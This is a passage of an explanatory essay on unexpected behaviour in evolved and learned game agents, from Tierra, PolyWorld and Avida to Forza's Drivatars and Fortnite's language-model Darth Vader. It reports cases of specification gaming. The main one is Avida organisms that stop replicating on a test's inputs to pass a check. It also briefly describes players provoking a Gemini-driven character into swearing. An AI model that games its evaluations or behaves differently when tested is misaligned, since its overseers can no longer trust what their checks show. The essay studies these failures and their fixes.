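A parasite with 51 instructions later got past this resistance, although 14 others of the same size that Ray tested could not. Other programs then evolved to exploit parasites. When a parasite ran such a program's copy procedure, the program took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself instead. These programs drove the parasites to extinction. Their successors, which had 61 instructions, could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheats with 27 instructions settled between them and intercepted the processor as it passed. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these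 different types".

Ray was delighted because he had hoped for variety. On an ordinary shared computer, a program that executed other users' code and seized their processors would be a security breach. Whether the same behavior is a fault depends on the owner's purpose.

Ray also influenced which programs survived, even though he gave them no score. Programs take turns on the processor, and a setting determines how long each turn lasts. Equal turns favor short programs because they finish copying themselves sooner, and small parasites multiplied under those conditions. If turn length is exactly proportional to program length, size makes no difference. If longer programs get more than a proportional share, selection favors length, and one such run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

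### PolyWorld's energy account

In Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, a carelessly designed energy rule made it advantageous for creatures to eat their relatives. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world in which creatures see, eat, mate, fight and learn. A new population usually can't sustain itself, so the program adds creatures, some bred from the best performers on a temporary score that rewards eating, mating, moving and living a full life. Once births replace deaths, the program stops adding creatures and survival becomes the only test.

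Everything a creature does costs energy. At each time step, it pays:

strength × (cost of its actions + cost of its brain + a fixed charge)

A creature uses more energy for vigorous actions than for feeble ones, and more if it has a large brain. The program tracks two kinds of energy for each creature, health energy and food energy. Eating raises both and activity lowers both, but an attack lowers only the victim's health energy. A creature whose health energy reaches zero dies and turns into food worth whatever food energy it had left, so a predator can kill a well-fed victim and still get a full meal.

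In early versions, the program gave newborns the energy they needed without taking it from their parents. The table shows an example in which two parents produce a child, kill it and eat it. Its numbers are invented, and it includes only the energy that matters for food.

| | Birth is free | Parents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' energy before mating | 120 | 120 |
| Parents' energy after the birth | 120 | 80 |
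| Child's energy | 40 | 40 |
| Parents' energy after eating the child | 160 | 120 |
| After 12 units for mating, fighting and eating | 148 | 108 |

If giving birth takes no energy from the parents, they gain 28 units each time and never have to look for food. If it does take energy from them, they lose 12 units each round and would starve living this way.

Yaeger used the name "indolent cannibals" for the creatures that evolved to stay close to their parents and offspring, and to mate with, fight, kill and eat one another. He corrected the energy accounting by making each parent give part of its own energy to its offspring, with a gene determining how much. After that, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where creatures that moved badly tended to collect.

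If free energy fully explained the behavior, the correction should have ended it. Yaeger therefore ran another test in which dead creatures left no food at all, and the same kind of colonies still formed. Their main advantage was that mates were always nearby, since two creatures in PolyWorld can mate only when they overlap and both try to. The free energy was a fault that made the behavior more common, but crowding would have helped the creatures breed even without it. Unlike the players who repaired the norns, Yaeger tested one suspected cause separately.

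Even with the corrected accounting, PolyWorld can still create energy from nothing, because it lets the designer set a minimum food value for a dead creature. If that minimum were 60 in the example, parents who had given 40 to their child would get 60 back by eating it and finish with 128, so eating children would again bring a net gain. Yaeger's program plots the difference between the food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum, which should settle at zero if the world conserves energy. Checking totals like this can reveal an energy error before anyone understands the behavior it encourages, provided that the totals include the energy of newborns and corpses.

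Other populations exploited the shape of their world. In a world without edges, where creatures that left one side reappeared on the other, they ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. In worlds with walls, some ran round and round the edge, where they met mates and found the bodies of earlier runners. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, a population evolved that kept turning rapidly, which kept it away from them. Yaeger had given these creatures vision and expected evolution to make use of it, but none of these strategies needed it, because the worlds were too easy to favor anything more complicated.

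### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Creatures can also exploit a predictable test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which was which in every generation so that a network couldn't inherit the answer. Some networks scored perfectly with almost no connections and hardly any information about the objects. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do the opposite of whatever had last been right. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

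Charles Ofria found that randomness was not enough in his work with Avida. Avida's organisms are programs that copy themselves, like Tierra's, but they also run faster if they perform certain calculations. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without some also evolving to copy themselves faster. To remove mutants that had become faster, he had the system pause after each mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment.

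Replication rates leveled off, as Ofria expected, and then began rising again. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, while the main environment varied them. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, but in the main environment they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the organisms didn't need to understand the test. The test eliminated fast mutants except those that happened to stop on its inputs.

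Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise because some organisms evolved to use the random inputs to decide whether to perform the calculations. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test.

This strategy can succeed because the organism takes the test only once per mutation, while its line keeps the benefit for as long as it continues unchanged. Suppose 100 such mutants arise and 50 pass. If their extra speed lets them leave 1.5 times as many descendants per generation as ordinary organisms, then relative to the rest they number 75 after one generation and about 112 after two, which more than makes up for the loss at the test. Random inputs stopped organisms from recognizing the test, but the test still sampled their varying behavior only once.

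The method that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, during the experiment, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A lucky result in one test no longer protected a fast-replicating line permanently. Avida is well suited to this method because it automatically records every mutation in every organism (Discover, 2005).

### How common is this?

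Lehman and colleagues gathered these cases by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received more than 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection, which represents the work of over 50 researchers. They concluded that such surprises are common.

The collection can't be used to estimate how common such surprises are, because nobody counted the experiments and people with uneventful results had no reason to answer the call for submissions. Ninety surprises would be a rate of 18 percent if there were 500 experiments, but less than 0.2 percent if there were 50,000.

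The collection can also understate how common exploits are, because researchers can only report the ones somebody noticed. Krcah noticed the somersaulting poles because their scores were absurdly high and their movements were easy to see. If a physics error makes a creature 5 percent faster but it still walks normally, the researcher will probably publish the walk without noticing the error. So the true rate could be higher or lower than the collection suggests. To measure it, someone would have to choose experiments before knowing their results and inspect the winning creatures in every one.

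The collection shows that these failures occur across different laboratories, simulators and methods. It also records which repairs the researchers tried, which may be more useful to a designer than knowing how often the failures occur.

### Evolution in the player's hands

In a game, the people who want a particular result may not have written the rules. Norns breed without the player's help, with occasional mutations, and players usually want healthy pets with reasonable lifespans. According to Creatures Wiki, a common mutation in *Creatures 3* and its companion game *Docking Station* makes norns age too quickly. Most players dislike these fast-agers, which die young and tend to mate a lot.

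Early death need not be a disadvantage in evolution if a creature breeds quickly. Suppose two lines of norns both double in size each generation, but one takes two hours per generation and the other takes one. After six hours, the slow line has grown eightfold and the fast line 64-fold. If the world has limited room, the fast line will take up most of it, even though the player likes those norns least.

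Immortal norns cause the opposite problem. Suppose a world can hold only 20 norns, and a mutation makes one newborn in 20 immortal. Only ordinary norns die and make room for new ones, so after about 400 births, on average, immortals will fill the world and no more norns can be born.

Players wrote add-ons to deal with both. The Norn of Infertility regularly injects fast-aging and immortal norns with chemicals that reduce their fertility. The Fast Ager Trap removes norns that have aged too quickly from the world and labels them. The trap may act too late, because a norn may have bred before it has aged enough for the trap to recognize it. Lowering fertility directly reduces the norns' reproductive advantage, but immortal norns still take up space. Neither add-on repairs the gene in the game's standard genome, so the mutation can reappear. People who design new breeds temporarily make their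 norns age fast so that late-life defects show up sooner, then restore normal aging before they release the breed.

In *NERO*, released in 2005, the player sets the fitness measure for a squad of robot soldiers by deciding which behavior to reward, and the soldiers evolve while the game is running. Players were encouraged to put up walls so that the soldiers would learn to go around them. During development, the soldiers repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. After the team fixed the bug, the soldiers learned to walk around. A player could not have fixed this by adjusting the rewards, because reaching the other side quickly was a sensible thing to reward and the soldiers did reach it.

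Bulitko, Carleton and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Positively Surprising Non-Player Characters in Video Games*, proposed evolving the animals and other background characters in games. Designers usually avoid surprising behavior in these characters, because a character that gets stuck in a corner or slides through a wall spoils the game. Bulitko and colleagues argued that evolution should make broken characters less likely, since only behavior that works in the game's world survives. The *NERO* soldiers are a counterexample. They evolved to walk up walls because doing so worked in their world.

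In a trial run by Bulitko and colleagues, simulated sheep inherited how strongly grass attracted them. When mutations were large, the sheep tended to evolve a stronger attraction to grass, and their populations seemed to die out sooner. The researchers suggest that the sheep may have eaten the grass too fast and starved. A sheep that eats faster does better than its neighbors until the grass is gone, so selection among individual sheep can favor a trait that kills the whole flock.

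They also estimated that finding good surprises might take hundreds of thousands or even millions of runs, too many for a person to watch. They proposed training a neural network to pick out unusual behavior for a designer to examine, but had not yet built it. Such a detector would presumably flag a soldier walking up a wall, but the designer would still have to judge whether players would enjoy it.

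Evolved programs have also found bugs in finished games. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next. The platforms blinked, and the program kept collecting points as it moved around. It scored nearly a million, and only the time limit stopped it. The previous record for such programs was around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had never heard of the bug.

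In a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. These wins counted under the contest's rules, but they weren't evidence that the program could play the game.

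### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents learned from reward instead of evolving, but like Tierra's hosts and parasites, each team kept changing the problem the other had to solve. Hiders and seekers moved around a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps, and could push objects and lock them so that the other team couldn't move them. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite score. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team received any reward for using boxes or ramps.

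Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the teams went through six strategies:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders pushed boxes into doorways, locked them and stayed inside.
3. The seekers pushed ramps up to the walls and climbed over.
4. The hiders locked the ramps or took them inside before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the hiders' shelter and dropped in.
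6. The hiders locked all the boxes and ramps before the seekers could move.

A person standing on a box can't drag it forward, because their feet push it backward and the two forces cancel. In OpenAI's simulator, however, an agent's command to move applied a force directly to its body, whether or not it was standing on the ground, and nothing received the opposite force. An agent on top of a box could therefore grab it and ride it. Sims's swimmers also moved in ways that real physics would not allow, because of a different error.

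OpenAI left box riding in the published experiment. The hiders' last strategy made it useless without anyone changing the physics, much as immune programs in Tierra stopped parasites that the rules still allowed.

The designers had to stop other tricks themselves. In rare cases, hiders grabbed a box, ran out of the arena and kept running. The seekers could not stop them, so OpenAI added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside. While developing the environment, OpenAI also saw hiders push ramps out of the arena through faulty collisions with the walls, and seekers run a ramp into a wall at the right angle to launch themselves into the air. Neither trick is among the six strategies from the finished experiment. An opponent can only suppress an exploit that hurts it and that it has some way to block. If a bug had let both teams move faster, neither would have gained by stopping it.

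## Copying people, including their bad habits

One fix OpenAI suggested for its circling boat was to have it imitate people. The *Forza* racing games had by then used imitation learning for eleven years. Their computer drivers, the Drivatars, finished their races, but they also picked up some of the ways people behave when crashing does them no harm, such as ramming other cars.

### A driver assembled from recorded corners

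Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed the first version of Drivatar for *Forza Motorsport* (2005). Players trained a Drivatar by completing driving tests, such as braking hard for a hairpin or taking a chicane at high speed, according to Guinness World Records' *Most advanced AI drivers in a videogame*.

Ralf Herbrich, who also worked on the fighting game *Tao Feng*, helped invent a method for building such drivers, described in *Personalized behavior of computer controlled avatars in a virtual reality environment* (Herbrich, Tipping and Hatton, 2006), a patent filed in 2003. The inventors wanted opponents with human flaws because a computer driver that follows a perfect line and corrects its steering 60 times a second is predictable and dull to race against.

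The method divides a track into segments and records the player's line through each segment several times. It stores each line as steering angles at several points along the segment. When the Drivatar comes to a new segment, the program compares the segment's shape and surface with those of the recorded ones. It then copies the player's line from the best match or blends lines from several segments, giving the most weight to the most similar. A separate control system steers the car towards the resulting line.

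Suppose a new bend turns through 80 degrees, and the player has recorded one bend of 85 degrees and another of 40. The program might give the first a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the player's steering angle at a certain point was 20 degrees in the sharper bend and 10 in the gentler one, the Drivatar aims for 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 degrees. The program can also mirror a right-hand bend to get a left-hand one, which doubles the data.

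Blending can produce a line that nobody drove. If the player steers left of a bump in one segment and right of it in a similar one, the average goes straight over the bump. Copying one recorded line, chosen at random, avoids this and makes the Drivatar less predictable. It also reproduces the player's mistakes, as intended. One of the laps in the patent's illustration hits a wall, and Herbrich and colleagues considered such imperfections part of the experience of racing a human.

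The game that went on sale may have worked differently. AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) describes the first Drivatar as a Bayesian neural network that rated its confidence in several possible actions, based on how often the player did something similar. The Drivatar took the action with the highest confidence. It had trouble with new tracks and unrecorded situations, and it could learn only from the cars its owner had driven.

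Neither description includes any attempt to work out what the player was trying to do, which the creature in *Black & White* was supposed to do when on its leash. But a badly taught Drivatar did little harm, because it was stored on the owner's hard drive and could reach another console only if somebody carried it there on a memory card.

### Learning from everyone

In 2013, *Forza Motorsport 5* moved the learning to Microsoft's servers. Each Drivatar still learned from its owner, but the system now also used data from all players. A player's Drivatar appeared as an opponent in other people's races.

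Dan Greenawalt, the game's director at Turn 10 Studios, illustrated the advantage with check braking, in which a driver brakes in front of a car that is following closely. He said in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 interview* that the system needs no concept of this maneuver. If 300,000 people out of a million do it, the system learns that people do it, on which tracks, and where the other cars are at the time. An individual Drivatar would then do it only if its owner had trained it to.

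Greenawalt offered check braking as an example of skilled racing, but it can also easily cause a crash. Counting how many people do it doesn't distinguish skilled uses from dangerous ones.

A Drivatar can repeat a bad habit more or less often than its owner does, depending on how the program turns its records into actions. Suppose people check-brake in 30 percent of the situations where they could. A program that copies proportions will also do it 30 percent of the time, but one that always takes the most common action will never do it. If people check-braked 60 percent of the time, the second program would do it every time.

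Some of the results pleased the developers. Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, Microsoft's account of Drivatars in the 2014 game, reports that the Drivatars started finding their own shortcuts across country. Leaving the road is part of the fun in *Forza Horizon*'s open world, but it would be cheating on a race track. The article also says that some Drivatars may use the player's car to bounce off in tight turns, and counts this among the differences that make them lifelike. Microsoft was promoting the game, so it had a reason to present collisions as a sign of personality.

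In a 2020 interview with Ars Technica, Greenawalt was less enthusiastic about the pooled data. After the move to servers, the drivers began showing "weird inaccuracies", according to Dexerto's *Forza developers reveal how they make super realistic AI drivers*, which summarizes the interview. The developers had to find ways to classify the data and refine what the system learned from.

### What the developers filtered out

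The system filtered out some behavior from the start. Just before *Forza Motorsport 5* came out, Greenawalt said that it was "not even allowed to record driving backwards" or spinning in circles, as quoted in ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5's Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*. *AI and Games how Drivatars work*, forum member cormack12's notes on a video version of the AI and Games article, adds another forbidden habit, slowing down for a corner by crashing into a car that is already there. The system also ignored the rewind button, which lets players undo a mistake. Otherwise, a player who rewound every crash could have trained a Drivatar that never crashed.

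A program can easily filter out backwards driving by measuring a car's direction, but ramming is harder to filter because a collision looks much the same in the data whoever caused it. Greenawalt insisted that Turn 10 had not trained Drivatars to run into people. He said the collisions usually happened because a player cut in front of a Drivatar and slammed on the brakes. If he was right, players caused some of the ramming they complained about. A filter that removed every lap with a collision would also remove the laps of people who had done nothing wrong.

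Turn 10 therefore also used rules that limited what a Drivatar could do, whatever it had learned. According to Dexerto, the Drivatars of people who were not the player's friends could not deliberately hit the player's car, even if their owners drove that way. Friends' Drivatars had more freedom, presumably because players find it funnier when a friend rams them.

Some players did not find the Drivatars' bad driving funny. *Forza Motorsport 6*, due in September 2015, introduced a switch that made them drive more professionally. Softpedia's *Players can choose less violent AI for their competitors* (2015) says that Turn 10 added it after feedback from fans. Greenawalt promised in Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing* that with the switch on, "You still get all their humanity, but they won't drive like jerks."

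For some players, reckless driving was part of what made a Drivatar seem human. In the thread *Drivatar tech and behavior* on *Forza*'s official forum, one player expected a nephew's Drivatar to ram at the first chance, as the nephew would. Instead, it had "all the sharp edges of the character sanded off" and was not much like him at all. This is one person's impression, and nobody in the thread compared the nephew's laps with his Drivatar's. But the design would be expected to have this effect, because a filter that removes a person's worst habits also removes part of what makes the copy recognizable. A game therefore can't offer both a faithful copy of a reckless driver and a clean race.

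There is little independent evidence that Drivatars drove like their owners. Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013) describes a reporter's races against them before the game's release. The reporter easily beat the easy Drivatars and often came last against the hardest, which were good at blocking. This shows that the difficulty setting worked, but not that the Drivatars drove like their owners. To test that, someone would have to hide the names and ask players to pick out their friends' Drivatars.

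### Why Turn 10 stopped copying players

For *Forza Motorsport* (2023), Turn 10 stopped its AI drivers from learning from players. Creative director Chris Esaki said the team had "ripped it all out", according to GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* (2023). He explained that if someone drove "like a little hooligan", that behavior carried over into the game, and other people had to race against unsafe drivers.

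A small share of players who ram other cars is enough to cause this problem. Suppose a race has 11 opponents, each copied from a randomly chosen player. If 5 percent of players ram other cars, 43 percent of races will contain at least one Drivatar that does. If only 1 percent do, about one race in ten will. The system worked only if nearly everyone drove cleanly, and previous games had few penalties to encourage that.

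The learning from players may also have been shallower than its reputation suggests. In *Forza Motorsport 7* (2017), computer drivers followed routes that a designer had drawn, according to PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff*. Each track had three such routes, and TechRadar's *This AI improvement changes everything in Forza Motorsport* reports that the drivers could only brake or accelerate fully or not at all. Anything a Drivatar had learned from its owner could affect its driving only within those limits.

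In the new game, Turn 10 ran thousands of simulated laps for each track layout and type of car to find a fast line. An opponent could still have a player's name, paint job and driver's suit, but its driving was not based on that player's. The drivers also had frozen policies, so they did not get faster as people played. In a demonstration on the Maple Valley track, the new driver was 13 seconds faster than the hardest one in *Forza Motorsport 7* in the same car.

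The new drivers had not learned from players, so they could not copy players' bad habits, but they still didn't race cleanly. PC Gamer's preview had praised their mistakes and crashes, which gave the impression that they were pushing to the limit. After release, Top Gear reported that some players found them erratic or overly aggressive. Turn 10 acknowledged complaints that they braked abruptly, braked too hard for mild corners and failed to accelerate out of them.

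### Fast alone, clumsy in traffic

Turn 10 first addressed these faults one at a time. By May 2024, it had adjusted how Drivatars behaved at race starts to make the run into the first turn smoother, according to Forza's *A Message to the Motorsport Community* (2024). Update 14 later made them less likely to hit the car in front when braking, according to Forza's notes for the update.

Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (April 2025) describes a more general cause. The simulated laps gave each driver a custom line on which it was very fast. In traffic, other cars often blocked that line, so the driver had to find another. It then drove less well and could hit other cars, run off the track or merge awkwardly as it tried to get back.

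This is distribution shift, since the drivers had trained on or near their ideal line and players raced them in traffic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver makes a mistake in 1 percent of corners when it is on a line it has practiced. Off that line, it makes mistakes in 20 percent of corners if it trained on a single line, or 3 percent if it trained on several. It is off its line in 2 percent of corners when alone on the track, and in half of them in traffic.

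| Corners with a mistake | Alone on the track | In traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one line | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Trained on several lines | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The driver trained on one line makes more than seven times as many mistakes in traffic, although its policy is the same. A studio that tested both drivers without traffic would see almost no difference between them. The problem is probably worse than the table shows, because a mistake in one corner often leaves the car off its line at the next, so one mistake tends to lead to another.

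One of Turn 10's earlier repairs may have exposed the fault. After launch, the studio had stopped the cars from following their racing lines too strictly. The change made sense, because a car that never leaves its line will drive into anything on it, but it also meant the cars were more often in places where they had not practiced.

Training on several lines covers those places. Suppose a track is 12 meters wide and the ideal line at some point runs 2 meters from the inside edge. If an AI driver has trained only on that line and another car forces it to the outside edge, it is 10 meters from any position it has practiced. If it has also trained on lines 6 and 10 meters from the inside edge, it is never more than 2 meters from a line it has practiced. Turn 10's new system takes a similar approach and lets a driver blend from one line into another as traffic requires.

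Wccftech reported in 2023 that the new game had nineteen driving lines for each combination of track, car and weather. Turn 10 later mentioned only one custom line for each layout and type of car. It is unclear how the two accounts fit together, but having many lines evidently had not prepared the drivers to race side by side.

Learning more lines also doesn't teach a driver what the car next to it will do. Turn 10 says the training covered "multiple lines of traffic" but doesn't explain how the other cars behaved. If they followed fixed paths, the driver would still be unprepared for a player who brakes early or swerves. Gran Turismo Sophy's trainers dealt with this by racing it against varied opponents.

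Forza Support's *Forza Motorsport Update 20 Release Notes* (2025) promised significant improvements in avoiding collisions and in side-by-side driving, especially at race starts. Neither the notes nor the earlier announcement gives collision counts from before and after the update, so the only evidence that players got cleaner races is the studio's own claim. The diagnosis is more convincing because it explains why the same drivers could be 13 seconds faster on an empty track but still be a nuisance when racing among other cars.

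Some shifts do no harm. When Turn 10 put Drivatars from older games into *Forza Motorsport 6*, which had new physics, Greenawalt told Gamereactor that they "instantly learnt how to drive the cars that day". They may not have needed to learn much. AI and Games describes a separate layer of the program that determines the speed and steering a car needs under the current physics, and the Drivatar only adjusts that layer to suit its owner's style. Because the learned part didn't control the car directly, a change in how cars handled affected it less.

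### The driver everyone blamed

In May 2026, within a week of the release of *Forza Horizon 6*, players were sharing clips of a Drivatar named bowie knife99 ramming them off the road. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* describes many memes and complaints, including one from a player who lost a large combination of stunt points after colliding with the Drivatar. Other players took revenge by forcing it into obstacles.

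The name looks like one a player might choose, which makes it tempting to conclude that somewhere there is a real bowie knife99 who drives like this. News sites gave three incompatible explanations:

- 80 Level's *Aggressive NPC driver terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 players* calls it a Drivatar that mimics real players, but adds that nobody has identified the person behind it.
- Gizchina's *Forza Horizon 6 Has a Villain* (2026) says that the developer, Playground Games, created it as one of several extra drivers outside the regular Drivatar system.
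- Game Industry Library's *How Forza rebuilt their Drivatar AI system*, an unsigned summary, says that the game's drivers learn from reward and borrow only names and paint jobs from players.

Playground's statements don't settle the matter. The one Pure Xbox quoted in May is about opponents being too fast and doesn't mention bowie knife99, ramming or where the drivers' behavior comes from. Speed is also weak evidence about learning, because when Drivatars got too far ahead, earlier *Forza* games slowed them down by changing their cars, for instance by adding weight.

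The cause is therefore unknown. The name isn't evidence of copying, since the 2023 *Forza Motorsport* already put players' paint jobs on drivers that had learned nothing from those players. Drivers in that game were also aggressive without having copied anyone. But a different studio makes the *Horizon* games, so a decision about one series doesn't prove anything about the other.

Bowie knife99 may not be unusual. Gould mentions in *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage* that other Drivatars appear in similar clips, which would fit a general aggression setting. If a million players each met bowie knife99 in ten races, and it hit them in one race out of 20, as often as every other Drivatar does, there would be 500,000 collisions, more than enough to explain the clips. Once the name is famous, players notice when it hits them and forget the other Drivatars that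 do. Players seeking revenge also add to the count. PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised* describes people ramming it even when this makes them lose the race, and a car that many players are trying to hit will be in a lot of collisions whatever its policy.

Players could test part of this by driving cleanly through a few hundred races at one difficulty setting and counting how often each Drivatar runs into them. If bowie knife99 hit them no more often than the others did, its reputation would come from its fame rather than its driving. If it hit them far more often, it would have a policy or setting of its own, but only Playground could say whether that came from a person, from training or from a designer.

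The update of 15 June adjusted the difficulty and also fixed "an issue with Drivatar race start behaviour", according to Forza Support's *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Update*. Gould hoped that fewer cars would now hit the player from the side at the start line, but did not expect their behavior to change otherwise. The writer at Windows Central hoped that Playground would leave bowie knife99 unchanged, because players enjoyed having a common enemy.

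### A Darth Vader that learned before the game

Characters that speak through a language model also copy people, but usually not the people who are playing. On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that players could recruit and talk to out loud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash language model generated the replies, and ElevenLabs software voiced them in an imitation of the actor James Earl Jones. Players soon got the character to swear. In one widely shared clip, Vader repeated a swear word back to the streamer Loserfruit while scolding her for vulgarity.

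Epic said that it had released a hotfix within 30 minutes and that the problem shouldn't happen again. A hotfix is a small change to a game that is already running. Half an hour is too short to retrain and test a language model, so Epic presumably changed the model's instructions or a filter on what it could hear or say.

A language model learns before release, mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. Its developers then train it further to be helpful and to avoid certain kinds of reply. In the game, the model receives a description of the character and the conversation so far, and produces a likely reply. Because the conversation includes the player's words, the character can repeat a swear word the player has just used. People often repeat a rude word when they object to it, so the training text contains many examples of a shocked character doing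 the same.

A conversation affects the model's next reply but doesn't change the model. If a hundred players got Vader to swear, the next player would still meet the same model. A fresh copy given the same instructions and the same conversation would be just as likely to swear, so the players had found a behavior that was already there. In *Forza Motorsport 5*, by contrast, a reckless driver could change the Drivatar that other people raced against.

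The fixes differ for the same reason. Turn 10 could stop recording bad driving, but Epic could not remove the swearing from the text that Gemini had learned from. Removing all of it might not help anyway, because a model that has never seen a swear word can't recognize one to avoid it. That leaves instructions and filters, which are quick to change but have to work in every conversation. A list of forbidden words won't catch an insult made of ordinary words, and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of the offensive replies players provoke would still let through a thousand in every million.

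## Limiting what a creature can learn, and when

Epic changed its Darth Vader only after players got it to swear. Designers can also limit a creature before anything goes wrong, by deciding what it can learn, what it knows at birth and when it stops learning. Each limit prevents some wrong lessons but has a drawback, usually that it also prevents useful lessons or takes a lot of the developers' time.

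### Fewer things to learn

The simplest limit is a short list of choices. Zucconi counts 11 actions and 26 categories of objects in the first *Creatures*. Six of the actions, such as pushing and getting, need an object, and the other five, such as sleeping and walking left, don't, so a norn can do 6 × 26 + 5 = 161 different things. If it could also use one object on another, such as giving a carrot to a second norn, those six actions would allow more than 4,000 combinations, and the norn would need far more experience to learn which were useful.

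A short list also rules out good lessons. In the original genome, a norn's brain cell can represent "hungry" or "bored" but not both at once, so a norn cannot store a lesson that holds only when it is both hungry and bored. And if the game puts a harmful food in the same category as good food, one bad meal can make a norn avoid both. *Vitra Canny Alpha Release* warns that confusing foods will ruin any *Creatures 2* genome, given enough hours.

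The fixed desires in *Black & White* set a similar limit. A creature could draw the wrong conclusion about fences, but it could not acquire a new desire to destroy them.

Designers can also remove a way of learning. To help norns apply old lessons to new situations, Grand and colleagues built a system in which a norn's brain cells competed to represent a pattern. They left the system disconnected because it caused problems.

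### Instincts, and norns without them

A norn's instincts are genes that attach a reward or punishment to an action in a certain situation. Of the 19 instincts in the first game, 11 reward a norn for obeying the player's commands, two encourage mating, and the other six cover needs such as eating when hungry and resting when tired. *Creatures 2* raised the total to 44.

Norns practice their instincts while they sleep. To rehearse eating, the program activates the brain's inputs for hunger and food together with the decision to push, which is how norns eat, and then releases reward. This strengthens the links involved, much as a real meal would. According to Malkin, a sleeping norn moves on to another situation every five seconds, so a norn with 44 instincts would get through them all in under four minutes. Norns also dream in the egg, so they hatch with some practice.

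A norn's experience can outweigh an instinct, and sleep can restore that instinct. But a norn that never sleeps will not rehearse the instincts that switch on in adulthood, and may behave as if it didn't have them.

Some players removed the instincts to see what creatures could learn without them. In *Norns, sans Instincts* (2010), a player of *Creatures 3* and *Docking Station* describes using an editor to mark every instinct gene in a genome "do not express", which left the genes in place but gave them no effect.

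The young norns died when left alone. A few lasted longer because they happened to eat, but even a norn that reached adulthood probably wouldn't know how to mate. The player once ran a script that kept hatching eggs for about eight hours and recalled only one successful breeding. There was no matching run with ordinary norns, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the missing instincts.

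Once the player had taught them the basics, these norns could usually look after themselves. They still had trouble when an action helped them only after a delay or a second step. They learned that lifts go up and down, but not that pressing a call button brings the lift. They had the same problem with food vending machines.

These norns also failed to learn to rest. As the player understood it, resting makes a norn sleepier until it falls asleep, and only sleep reduces sleepiness. Suppose each second of rest adds one unit of sleepiness, and after ten seconds the norn falls asleep and loses 50 units. A norn that gets up after five seconds has received five small punishments and no reward. The more often this happens, the less likely it is to rest long enough to fall asleep and get the reward. With the instinct, it would have practiced resting before it hatched.

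Instincts therefore matter most for lessons that a creature would otherwise die before learning or give up on too early. They also add faults, such as the *Creatures 3* norns' obsession with pushing buttons. Their timing matters too. The modder behind the Vitra genome delayed the instincts about walls so that young norns could first learn to eat and sleep, and accepted that they would keep walking into walls.

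### Learning that ends before release

The walking robots that attack players in *ARC Raiders*, a 2025 shooting game from Embark Studios, learned to walk from reward in training, and their policy is frozen during play. They can get over obstacles and recover when knocked off course, and many players suspected that they were learning from the people they fought. Martin Singh-Blom, who leads Embark's machine learning research, denied this in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*.

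Embark used learning because it wanted robots with legs to obey simulated physics. An explosion can push such a robot anywhere, so animators cannot prepare every step in advance, and the team found no other method that worked. The robots learn only how to place their feet and move. Flying drones use conventional control software, and written rules decide where every robot goes. Design director Virgil Watkins had given PCGamesN a similar account before the game came out. The announcement of a conference talk by Singh-Blom (2026), *Learning to Move*, is worded more grandly: "Each motion emerges from experience, not scripts." That is true of the legs, but a reader could easily think it refers to tactics.

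Players were right that the robots improved. Embark's developers watch gameplay clips and build training scenarios to encourage behavior they like. They place objects at random in these scenarios, because behavior learned from recordings of real games could break when a level changes. After streamers hid in a tunnel that a robot called the Leaper couldn't get through, the team improved the robot's pathfinding and detection, according to FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders robots don't learn on player data*. The robots also used to measure the height of the ground from a grid above their bodies, which failed under a roof. A better system let them walk through buildings, and a player hiding in one might well have thought that the robots had learned where people hide.

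A frozen policy can still surprise the people who trained it. Someone at Embark made a video of a Leaper inside a dome that the team hadn't known it could enter, and nobody could explain how it got there. Singh-Blom pointed out that with millions of players, one-in-a-million events happen all the time. A studio that tests for 10,000 hours has a 1 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in a million hours of play, but players will see it about ten times in 10 million hours. Freezing still helps because every player has the same policy, so the studio can study one copy and repair them all.

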